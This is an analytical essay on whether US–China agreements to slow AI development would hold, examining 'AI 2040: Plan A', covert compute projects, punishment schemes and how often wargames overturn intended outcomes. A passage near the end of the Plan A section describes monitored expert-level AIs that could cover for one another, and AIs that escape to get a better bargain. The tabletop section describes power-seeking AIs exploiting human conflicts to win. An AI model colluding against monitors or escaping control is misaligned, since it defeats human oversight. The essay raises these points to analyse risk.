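Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes growing risks that both states share, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it. RAND has also modelled the leader's first decision, whether to accelerate at all, as a trade-off between the advantage of being first and the perceived risks. If both governments came to fear the technology enough, they might hold back even without a threat of sabotage, but a leader that feared only its rival would have more reason to hide its project than to stop it.

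### Disagreements about facts and about preferences

Better evidence could settle some of these disputes without changing anyone's values. Others turn on what governments would be willing to risk.

| Question | Kind of disagreement | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Would a rival notice in time? | Fact (visibility) | How well past intelligence estimates matched what foreign AI projects were really doing |
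| How quickly could automated research produce a decisive lead? | Fact (speed) | Whether leading companies pull further ahead as AI does more of their research |
| How far would sabotage set a project back? | Fact (vulnerability) | How long companies take to recover from break-ins, outages and lost chip supplies |
| Would the leader give up its chance of dominance? | Preference | Whether its government restrains its own companies while they are ahead |
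| How much would the rival risk to avoid domination? | Preference | What it has sacrificed before to stop a threatening shift in power |
| Would the leader go to war over a lost project? | Preference | How nuclear-armed states have responded to attacks on programmes they valued |

How much a state fears losing depends partly on what it believes about the race. According to Mazarr, American officials assume they can stay ahead, while Chinese experts expect a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. If so, neither government currently expects the sudden defeat that would justify sabotage. That could change if one company's research suddenly accelerated. The lack of publicly known attacks on AI projects is therefore weak evidence of what a frightened government would do, and covert attacks might not become public anyway.

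Evidence about speed would not settle whether China's leaders would accept domination to avoid a nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Those efforts show that a state may use force to prevent a dangerous breakthrough, but Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. The comparison is therefore better evidence of what a state would do to a weaker rival than of what China would do to the United States.

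## Would the parties keep the agreement in AI 2040: Plan A?

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project released in July 2026, relies on a deal that both the United States and China are supposed to prefer to racing to superintelligence, whereas MAIM relies on the fear of sabotage to hold back the race. In the scenario, the deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

An American president proposes the deal in 2029. Both countries declare their data centres and pause the training of new models. After long negotiations, training resumes at monitored sites, and developers have to publish their algorithms and methods, but not their models' weights. In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo explains that slower progress and open research let other companies and countries catch up, so no developer has an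 overwhelming lead.

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, describes the later stages in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities at the same rate, then stop in the mid-2030s, when AI systems are about as capable as the best human experts. These systems work on alignment, the problem of giving AI the goals people intend. Around 2040, once people are very sure that the AIs are aligned, they give the AIs powers such as control of nuclear weapons.

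Alexander says that the deal has to benefit each side even if the other tries as hard as it can to cheat, which amounts to claiming that it is an equilibrium. The scenario tests only part of that claim, because China and other countries follow their incentives while the United States makes only good choices by assumption. The audit below therefore has to consider American deviations that the scenario rules out.

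| Choice | Strongest alternative | Verdict | Assumption it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States signs | Keep racing while it is ahead | Close | Its leaders think they could easily lose control of AI |
| China signs | Refuse and catch up by itself | Best | China expects to fall further behind |
| Both keep the terms | Run a covert project | Close | The other side would probably find it early |
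| Either ends the deal over a suspected breach | Stay in and demand more inspections | Dominated | The evidence is ambiguous |
| Both stay in through the 2030s | Leave openly once the gap has closed | Close | Leaving would cost a state its newest data centres |

### Why each government would sign

Kokotajlo puts the chance of a total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if Plan A goes ahead. Suppose an American president values winning the race at 100, a successful deal at 80 and a catastrophe at 0. The deal is worth 0.85 × 80 = 68, so the president should sign only if the chance that racing ends in catastrophe is above 32%. Kokotajlo thinks that losing control is more likely than not under present conditions, so on his beliefs signing is clearly right, but a president who put the risk at 10% would refuse.

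China's position looks easier. Alexander argues that Beijing shares the worry about losing control and is also behind, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. *Is it Actually a Deal?* questions whether China would see itself as losing. It puts the American lead in models at perhaps eight months and lists many industries that China leads, including batteries, industrial robots and electricity generation. If China doesn't expect to lose, it might not accept such invasive inspections.

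One of the scenario's authors conceded that the case for China signing would be much weaker if China caught up or failed to see that a gap of a few months could be fatal, but added that the United States would then have more reason to want a deal. This is true, but both governments must want a deal at the same time, so there must be a period when China fears falling behind and the United States, though ahead, fears what it is building.

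Even then, the United States and China might not find acceptable terms. Zvi Mowshowitz collects several such objections in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* (2026). One commentator, Yishan, thinks China might accept equality in AI but would never accept a deal that enshrines American superiority. Another, Prakash, says the United States will insist on staying ahead. Mowshowitz replies that if Yishan is right, there are probably no terms both would accept, but that many past agreements looked impossible until governments had a strong enough reason to make them. Friedman lists what the negotiators would have to settle, including who sets the capability thresholds and who inspects infrastructure linked to the military.

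Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He expects this to slow China too, because Chinese progress largely follows American progress. The United States would not have to wait for a treaty, but it could no longer offer its own slowdown in exchange for one, because China would already have that benefit.

### What a covert project could achieve

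In one branch of the scenario, China builds a secret AI project under a hydroelectric dam. AI 2040: Plan A predicts that such projects would fail mainly for lack of chips. Most AI chips are in data centres too large to hide, and inspectors can trace many of the rest through sales records. Alexander reports an estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. The secret project has computing power equal to about 500,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or one four-hundredth of the world's total at the start of 2029, which is equivalent to about 200 million H100s.

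According to a reply on the authors' behalf in the comments on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, even if China had competently diverted chips before the deal, the covert project would have about 30 times less computing power than the leading laboratories had at that point. It would also struggle to use legally available expert-level AIs for its research, because monitors would be watching those AIs. The authors estimate around a 10% chance that a covert project would reach "top-expert-dominating AI" undetected before 2040. They chose this milestone because they expect very fast progress after it, with superintelligence following in about two months by default.

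A reader on the AI Futures Project's blog quotes a similar figure from the scenario's text, a "less than 10%" chance that a covert project both stays hidden and progresses fast enough to win. The two estimates are compatible, since a project that has secretly reached expert level has not yet won.

A 10% chance of success is not enough to support the quoted passage's conclusion that a covert project would not be worth attempting. If China would gain nine times as much by winning as it would lose by failing, it would break even on average at those odds. The other 90% also combines two kinds of failure with very different consequences. Discovery could end the agreement, while a project that stays hidden but progresses too slowly would lose China little more than the money spent on it. To judge whether China would cheat, a reader needs to know how likely each kind of failure is.

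The same reply gives the deal about a 50% chance of dissolving or seriously degrading by 2040. This weakens the deterrent. In the earlier slowdown example, a lasting agreement was worth 60 points to State B and a collapse 20. If the agreement has an even chance of collapsing, keeping it is worth only 40, so State B loses only 20 points by being caught, instead of 40. A government that expects a collapse may also want a covert project as insurance.

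Open research also helps a party that cheats. *AI 2040: Plan A* tries to limit this by having progress come mainly from more computing power, which a covert project lacks, and less from new algorithms, which it could copy. The plan also opposes publishing the weights of frontier models. Its estimates are still uncertain. *Additional research for Plan A* says that members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and think more work could improve the analysis considerably.

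### Signing in order to cheat

The reader who quoted the passage objected that China could gain even if its covert project never won, because signing would slow the United States. The reader concluded that signing and cheating would be "a win for China no matter the outcome".

The objection is right about signing, but its account of cheating is incomplete because China gets the American slowdown whether or not it cheats. Suppose an open race is worth 20 to China and the full slowdown adds 30. If China cheats and the United States finds out halfway through, China has already received half the benefit of the slowdown, or 15. A covert victory adds 40.

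| What China does | What happens | Worth to China |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses the deal | Open race | 20 |
| Signs and complies | The deal lasts | 50 |
| Signs and cheats | The United States finds out halfway through | 35 |
| Signs and cheats | The project stays hidden but is too slow | 50 |
| Signs and cheats | The project wins | 90 |

China does better by signing and cheating than by refusing, whatever the outcome. But if the project has a 10% chance of winning, cheating is better than complying only when the chance of discovery is below about 27%. If discovery would come almost immediately and China would then lose the whole slowdown, the threshold falls to 13%. These invented figures leave out the project's cost and any further punishment, both of which would make cheating less attractive.

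The objection does show that China's signature would be weak evidence of its intentions, since a government that planned to cheat would sign too. It also shows that China could deviate without secrecy, by complying for several years, learning from the published American research, and leaving once it had caught up. Inspectors would have nothing to find, and the United States could not take the knowledge back. Another reader accepts this and describes Plan A as America giving up some of its lead in exchange for several years of alignment research, knowing that China will cheat in small ways and eventually leave. On that view, the plan can succeed even if the agreement isn't an equilibrium for the whole decade, provided that the research is finished before the agreement breaks down.

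American cheating gets less attention in the story. Yet if each country hid the same share of its chips, the United States would have the bigger covert project because it has more chips.

### Punishing a violation

Plan A's main penalty is "mutually assured compute destruction". China puts its new data centres in Canada and America puts its own in Mongolia, so each country's sites are within easy reach of the other. If the deal ends, America and Canada move to seize the Chinese sites, and China destroys its chips to keep them out of American hands. In Mongolia, the roles are reversed. Kokotajlo also mentions kill switches that the rival would control. The aim is to return both countries to roughly the computing power they had before the deal, without a war.

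After a complete collapse, this threat is believable. China is about to lose the Canadian sites anyway, so it gives up nothing by destroying them, and the United States has a strong reason to stop China from using them in a race. As in the ten-year slowdown, the threat is much less believable after an ambiguous breach, such as an unexplained gap in the chip records, because a president who ended the deal over it would lose America's newest data centres too.

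In the scenario, the parties settle smaller disputes by bargaining. In 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release. American regulators want to ban the technique, while Chinese regulators think it is safe. The two presidents threaten and yell at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to ban it in both countries. *Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that governments would hesitate to put their economies at a rival's mercy without agreed procedures for disputes. One of the scenario's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose, and that even a loose arrangement would be better than the present situation.

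That answer defends Plan A as an improvement but doesn't explain what would deter small breaches. Milder penalties, such as shutting down a few of the offender's sites for six months, would do more to deter them.

A state could also trigger the destruction for reasons unrelated to AI safety. In the same critique's example, the Chinese and American economies are equal in size, but China depends less on AI chips, so destroying them would cut American output by half and Chinese output by a third. China's economy would then be a third larger than America's. The critique adds that nuclear deterrence benefits from radar that can detect a launch, whereas experts may disagree about whether a dangerous AI development has begun. Each government would therefore have reason to fear that the other might trigger the destruction by mistake or on a pretext.

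### Staying in as AI improves

The data centres that make the agreement attractive also make its failure more dangerous. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson points out that the world's computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times as fast. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year before the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

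If the race might be over in a day, a state that breaks out of the agreement at night could win before its rival's leaders have met. AI 2040: Plan A relies on compute destruction to prevent this, so the rival must be able to destroy the chips within hours and willing to order it almost at once. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, accepts that building so many data centres makes sense only if verification and compute destruction are reliable and growth brings large benefits.

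Prosperity gives governments a reason to stay in the agreement. In the scenario, America pays every citizen a dividend linked to computing power, which rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for steep falls in prices. Ending the deal would destroy much of the computing power behind those payments, which few politicians would want to explain to voters. But America's dependence on the payments also makes its threats to end the deal harder to believe.

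Unequal growth could undo the bargain even if nobody cheated. Alexander gives the example of America's economy growing by 150% a year while China's grows by 100%. If they began equal, America's would be about nine times as large after ten years. The scenario therefore has countries limit growth to one doubling a year by capping and trading computing power. This protects the balance between them, but it also adds another limit that a government could benefit from evading.

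A government that wants a decisive advantage has another reason to break the agreement before the handover in 2040, because seizing that advantage will be hard once aligned AIs control the nuclear weapons. AI 2040: Plan A reduces the usual danger of a known end date by making the handover depend on progress in alignment. Kokotajlo says the pause could continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved.

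### Voters, firms, outsiders and the AI systems

The US presidential election in 2032 or 2036 could bring in a president who thinks the deal was a mistake. Mowshowitz reports that the critic Ramez Naam considers the danger behind the plan made up and its restrictions authoritarian. Another critic, Poplicola, argues that the scenario takes too little account of American hostility to China's form of government. A president who agreed with either of them would have a reason to leave the deal even if China had kept every term. Plan A expresses the hope that AI forecasting tools will help voters and politicians see why the deal is worth keeping. This may be optimistic, because voters would first have to trust the tools.

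"AI 2040: Plan A" predicts that the leading AI companies would strongly oppose the deal, since it would stop them from accumulating power. Once the deal took effect, each firm would gain less from a discovery because its rivals could copy it. This is meant to slow capabilities research, but it would also reduce the reward for safety research. A firm might keep a breakthrough secret, especially if publishing it could lead to a ban, as happens in the 2031 dispute. Inspectors can monitor training runs much more easily than researchers' ideas.

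Alexander says that countries other than the United States and China could do little to interfere, and would follow the rules in return for access to the AIs, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth. He warns that no deal of this kind would work if advanced AI stopped needing enormous computing power. Once researchers could train a dangerous system on university hardware, anyone could hide the computers. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement fears that open research would speed up the discovery of an algorithm that makes this possible, and wants governments to restrict publication. Someone replying on the authors' side warns that restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge the risks and check safety claims. Another commenter thinks such a breakthrough is unlikely because people have pursued more brain-like designs for years without success.

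The plan also depends on how the expert-level AIs behave. Plan A keeps them in guarded data centres, where AIs from other companies and countries watch them. One reader doubted that any regulation could control millions of extremely intelligent agents. Monitoring by rival systems should help if at least some of them are honest, but it could fail if they all gained by covering for one another. If an AI escapes, people are prepared to bargain with it instead of treating it purely as an enemy. Mowshowitz warns against plans that reward misaligned AIs more than aligned ones. An AI that expects a better offer after escaping than it gets for good behaviour has an incentive to escape.

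### Two games with different leaders

Someone who played in two of the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercises reported that the result depended heavily on which country wanted the deal. In the first, the US government was more worried about AI and more competent than the players would expect in reality. It led an international agreement to pause for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the second, called "Optimal China", China had those qualities instead and considered both human extinction and American dominance unacceptable. The other players acted as they expected their real counterparts would, and the AIs won easily.

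The player attributes the difference to bargaining power. When the United States proposes a pause, its alternative is to carry on and probably win the race, at some risk of an AI takeover. China will therefore accept almost any deal that gives it a share of the future. When China makes the proposal, it has little to offer an American government that is ahead and doesn't fear a takeover. Even friendly countries were reluctant to help China, which couldn't persuade Brazil to support its counterproposal because Brazil was afraid to oppose the United States.

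Kokotajlo thought China could have played more boldly and pressed for a deal earlier, and said he would like to play again. China's players had little time, since the game began about nine months before superintelligence. A game that started two years earlier could test whether China would gain bargaining power by adding computing capacity or finding allies.

Two games are too few to show that American leadership changes the outcome. If humans had an even chance of winning under either arrangement, this pair of results would occur a quarter of the time. The AIs' randomly drawn goals may also have affected the results. In "Optimal China" they included a strong desire for power, and the AIs exploited conflicts between people. To isolate the effect of leadership, the organisers would need to run both versions several times with the same AI goals.

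The first game also didn't test the hardest American decision, because the organisers gave the United States a government that already wanted a pause. The game is evidence that other countries might join such a government in pausing, but it covered only the last months before superintelligence, so it can't show whether they would keep the agreement for ten years.

### Whether a stricter ban would reduce cheating

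The agreement MIRI proposed in 2025 prohibits more than Plan A does. It would prevent the development of superintelligence until people could build it safely, and MIRI accepts that countries would go without some beneficial AI in the meantime. MIRI also acknowledges that the United States would give up its lead and that inspections could expose sensitive information.

A stricter ban would make a covert project harder to complete, because the project would have fewer advanced legal models and new methods to copy. A large data centre would also look more suspicious if few existed. One commenter, discussing a version in which governments dismantle the chip supply chain, put the chance that spies would find a covert project at over 70%. The commenter added that chips may wear out after about five years, so a long project would need a secret source of replacements.

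But a covert project that succeeded would be worth more under a ban. In Plan A, 100,000 hidden chips would matter little next to the enormous legal supply, but they might give a state a real advantage if nobody else could build advanced AI. In the earlier break-even formula, the incentive to cheat depends on the prize multiplied by the chance of winning it, so a ban that doubled the prize and halved the chance would leave the incentive unchanged. The ban would have a clearer advantage if the agreement collapsed, because fewer data centres would be ready to power a sudden race.

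AI 2040: Plan A argues for its agreement over a complete shutdown partly on the grounds that a shutdown would probably be unstable, and that even a well-run one could plausibly collapse within a decade or so. Alexander cites the nuclear agreement with Iran, which barely lasted two years, and the START treaties between Washington and Moscow, which lasted for decades before the last one expired in 2026. But the paper also gives Plan A only about an even chance of surviving intact from 2029 to 2040, so these estimates don't show that it would last much longer than a shutdown. The stronger argument for Plan A is that its expert-level AIs might solve alignment before the agreement fails, but that depends on those AIs being safe enough to trust with the work.

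## How often exercises overturn the intended outcome

The AI Futures Project gives Plan A even odds of lasting until 2040, which is a judgement. Readers could check such judgements against a record of how often players overturn a scenario's ending. Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't report such a rate for Intelligence Rising, and the AI Futures Project doesn't report one for its own exercise. Organisers would have to agree on what to count before they could calculate one.

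### What counts as an overturn

A game overturns the intended outcome if the organisers wrote that outcome down before play, a player then departed from the script without breaking the rules, and this changed the outcome. In the ten-year slowdown, the intended outcome is that both states are still keeping to the cap in year ten.

| What happens in the game | Overturn? |
|---|---|
| State B secretly rents computing power, and State A finds out and leaves | Yes |
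| Inspectors catch State B renting in year three, it stops, and the cap lasts until year ten | No, because the ending is the same |
| Both states comply, but a dice roll produces a false alarm that ends the agreement | No, because chance ended it |
| State B's player gets bored and starts a war that State B would not want | No, because the player abandoned the role |
| Time runs out in year four with the cap in place | Unknown, so leave it out of the count |

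Many cases involve both a choice and a dice roll. An adjudicator can separate their effects by replaying the turn with the same roll and the scripted action. If the agreement survives in the replay, the player's choice changed the outcome.

A player can overturn the intended outcome without gaining from it, as when State B's player wrecks the agreement through a mistake that leaves State B worse off. A firm may also gain by departing from the scenario without changing the ending, for example by hiding a small training run.

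### Millennium Challenge 2002

In July and August 2002, the American military held an experiment with 13,500 personnel, live and simulated forces, and a budget of $250 million. According to the U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, the experiment was meant to assess whether a task force could carry out "rapid decisive operations" within the decade. The scenario was set in 2007 and pitted the American side, Blue, against Red, a rogue commander in a Gulf country. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, played the commander.

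Van Riper explained his decisions in a secret report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002). Blue had moved large forces into the Gulf, ignored his offers to talk and sent an ultimatum that expired on 27 July. He concluded that Blue would attack and that he had to strike first. The day before the deadline, he rehearsed with about two-thirds of the aircraft he planned to use, and Blue didn't react. His forces used couriers and signal lights because Blue could intercept their radios. They attacked with missiles, aircraft and ships, including commercial vessels, and defeated the fleet in ten minutes, according to the National Security Archive (2024). An auditor might have predicted this on paper, because Red could infer from the ultimatum when Blue would attack and had no reason to wait.

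The organisers restored most of the fleet, ruling that Red had destroyed only four ships, none of them major warships or amphibious ships. Van Riper reports that they based the losses on the minimum number of ships Blue needed to continue. From 29 July, the exercise director gave orders to Red's forces directly. Red switched on its air-defence radars so that Blue could find and destroy them. When Blue later lacked the strength to take four disputed islands, the organisers had Red's troops on two of them surrender.

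The organisers also refused to let Van Riper use nerve gas against an invasion, saying it didn't fit his character. He replied that the character's profile clearly included a willingness to use it. General Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, gave a different reason at a press briefing, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He said the transport aircraft for the landings were available for only 36 hours, so Blue could not wait for the gas to clear. Organisers need to put each player's briefing on record before play, or they can dismiss any inconvenient move as out of character.

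Kernan confirmed that Red had sunk the fleet but thought the simulation had made it too easy. The live ships had to use training lanes close to shore, and the software placed their simulated counterparts there too, whereas the navy would normally have stayed beyond the horizon. Operators had also switched off some of the ships' simulated defences because they kept attacking commercial traffic. Other errors helped Blue, which fired 67 more ship-launched missile interceptors than Van Riper thought the navy could have had by then. Rerunning the attack with the fleet further out and its defences on would have shown how much the result depended on those two flaws.

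Continuing the exercise was reasonable, since thousands of troops were waiting to train and Kernan wanted to study how commanders planned and communicated. But the later landings can't show that Blue's plan would have survived an opponent free to choose its own moves. Kernan denied that anyone had decided the results in advance, and the planning documents that Van Riper quotes don't name a winner. However, the timetable depended on Blue still having a fleet to land troops from, so the opening battle nearly counts as overturning the intended outcome.

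### The Sigma games on Vietnam

In early 1964, Walt Rostow, the State Department's head of policy planning, argued that a credible threat to bomb North Vietnam's industry would make the North rein in the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in the South. He reasoned that the North's leader, Ho Chi Minh, had "an industrial complex to protect" (quoted in Ford, *The US Decision to Go Big in Vietnam*). A working group under Robert Johnson, another State Department official, examined the idea on paper, in what was in effect an incentive audit. It concluded that the North cared more about controlling all of Vietnam than about its factories, and would respond to escalation by escalating too.

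The Pentagon tested the strategy that April in a game called SIGMA I-64. A summary of the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Memorandum to Planning Group Members May 19, 1964* (1964) describes three teams of about 15 players, two moves over four days, and free adjudication, in which organisers use their judgement to decide outcomes. The American team included some firm believers in air power. Despite heavy bombing in the game, North Vietnam increased its military pressure on the South. The American team then had to choose between a wider war that might bring in China and a retreat that would damage the United States' credibility.

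Curtis LeMay, the head of the air force, angrily accused the organisers of rigging the game. Two CIA officers who had played made nearly the opposite complaint, that other players had too readily assumed bombing would weaken the North. *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) reports that the Sigma series ran from 1962 to 1967 and kept leading to the same conclusion about bombing, despite changes in scenario, rules and players. That consistency is some evidence against LeMay's charge, but the Pentagon's Joint Staff ran the whole series and may have carried the same assumptions from game to game.

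The United States nevertheless began sustained bombing in early 1965. George Ball, the under secretary of state, had asked his superior why they were considering it when a game had shown that it wouldn't work. Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the results got past the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, to President Lyndon Johnson. *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* (Kempster, 1985) reports that Robert Johnson thought the president probably did read them. Robert Johnson thought that policymakers saw no alternative to bombing because they expected a negotiated settlement to lead to an early communist takeover. His group couldn't suggest a better strategy either. A sponsor may accept that players have overturned a plan and still follow it if every other option looks worse.

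The Hoover Institution reports that the Sigma games also predicted a commitment of as many as 500,000 American troops, a level the United States reached by the end of 1967. Schneider warns against judging a game by whether it predicted the future. People remember the Sigma games partly because the war matched them, so their success is weak evidence of how often such games are right.

### A test of animal advocates' strategies

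Sentient Futures, an organisation that works for the welfare of all sentient beings, held a game in Warsaw in September 2025 to test whether animal advocates' strategies would survive rapid progress in AI. Nineteen leaders of the movement played governments, AI companies, farming businesses, advocates, funders and the media in four rounds over three hours.

The strategies mostly failed. The American government banned cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells, in the first round. Campaigns in Africa against a Chinese system of AI-run chicken farms had little effect on consumers, who cared more about price and availability. Vegan employees at an AI company went on strike over its work for animal agriculture, which helped until AGI arrived and the government ordered their dismissal. The United States and China agreed to pause AI development, but the pause soon collapsed, and the game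 ended close to a world war.

An advocate planning a strike can learn from this that employees may lose their leverage once AI can replace them. But Sentient Futures doesn't report any outcome that the organisers or players wrote down beforehand, and one participant doubted that the advocates had prepared a proper strategy. An earlier version of the game also ended with American and Chinese escalation. The organisers adapted both versions from the AI 2027 exercise, so their shared design may explain why they ended the same way.

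### The tally

| Exercise | Runs | Intended outcome | What happened | Overturn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA I-64 | 1 | Bombing makes North Vietnam rein in the Viet Cong | The North fights harder | Yes, if the rulings were fair |
| Millennium Challenge 2002 | 1 | American landings go ahead on schedule (implied) | Red sinks the fleet, and the organisers restore it | Probably |
| Intelligence Rising | 43 | None reported | Teams race and often break agreements | Can't tell |
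| AI 2027 exercise | Over 30 | None reported | Endings vary, and some runs include an invasion of Taiwan | Can't tell |
| Games with a government that wants a pause | 2 | None reported | Humans win when America leads, AIs when China does | Can't tell |
| Animal advocates' game | 1 | None reported | Most of the advocates' strategies fail | Can't tell |

Only the two military exercises had an intended outcome clear enough to judge, and players overturned it in both. That doesn't suggest a rate near 100%, because both exercises are famous because players did so. The AI games have been run far more times, but they have no recorded intended outcome to compare the results with.

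### How many games a rate needs

Even with a clear definition, a few games can't establish a rate. In 43 games of Intelligence Rising, no team delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns. If the games were independent and each had a chance *p* of a delay, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − *p*)^43. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 7%, so the games would rule out only higher rates with 95% confidence.

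But the games were not independent, because they shared facilitators, and not every game offered a team the choice. If only 20 did, the limit would rise to 14%. If the 43 games were so alike that they gave only as much information as ten independent ones, the limit would be 26%.

Small counts are just as uncertain when the result looks one-sided. Suppose players break four out of five agreements. The natural estimate of the failure rate is 80%, but the result would be compatible with any true rate from about 28% to 99%, so an author couldn't conclude from it that most such agreements fail.

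Finding a deviation at least once takes fewer games if it is common:

| Share of games in which the deviation occurs | Games needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 50% | 5 |

If exercises overturn the intended outcome about half the time, organisers would need about 96 independent games to estimate that rate to within ten percentage points. At four hours each, that is nearly 400 hours of play, about twice the total for Intelligence Rising.

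### How the record becomes distorted

Suppose that players overturn the intended outcome in 20 games out of 100. If organisers publish half of the overturned games because they make good stories, but only a tenth of the others, readers will see ten overturns in 18 games, or 56%. If embarrassed sponsors reverse those proportions, readers will see two overturns in 42 games, or 5%. Millennium Challenge illustrates both pressures. Newspapers covered the upset within weeks, but when a researcher at the National Security Archive requested Van Riper's report in 2013, the Pentagon took eleven years to release part of it.

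Authors can also remove overturns from the record by revising a scenario before they release it. Suppose players overturn a draft in eight games out of ten, the author fixes the weak points, and players then overturn the new version in two out of ten. The published scenario's rate is 20%, but the 80% rate, which the author may never mention, is a better guide to how far to trust that author's untested first drafts. *AI 2027* drew on its authors' exercises, so players may have exposed problems that readers never saw.

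Resetting an exercise can also hide an overturned outcome. Millennium Challenge was a success for Blue if scored by its final days, but a defeat if scored at the first decisive departure from the plan. Organisers who continue after an upset shouldn't count the rest as another independent game, because the players have already seen the opponent's best move.

### What a pre-registered test would record

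In a pre-registered test, organisers publish their plan before they collect any results. For a scenario, the plan would contain:

- the exact version of the text, the intended outcome and the decisions that lead to it;
- the players' briefings, the rules and the odds for any dice rolls;
- the number of games and the conditions for abandoning one;
- the criteria for calling a result an overturn, bad luck, a player ignoring the role, or a game in which the choice never arose.

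After each game, two people who don't know what the organisers hope to find would independently classify it, using the sealed orders, dice rolls and rulings. The organisers would publish every game, including abandoned ones and those the two people classified differently.

Suppose a team runs 60 games of the slowdown. In eight, State B's player never gets a real chance to cheat. In 12 of the other 52, a player's choice makes the agreement collapse. The overturn rate is then 12 out of 52, or 23%. If the games are independent, the true rate for similar players under the same rules is probably between about 13% and 37%. The team should also report how many of the 12 choices left the actor better off, because a scenario that fails through players' mistakes needs different changes from one that fails because cheating benefits the actor.
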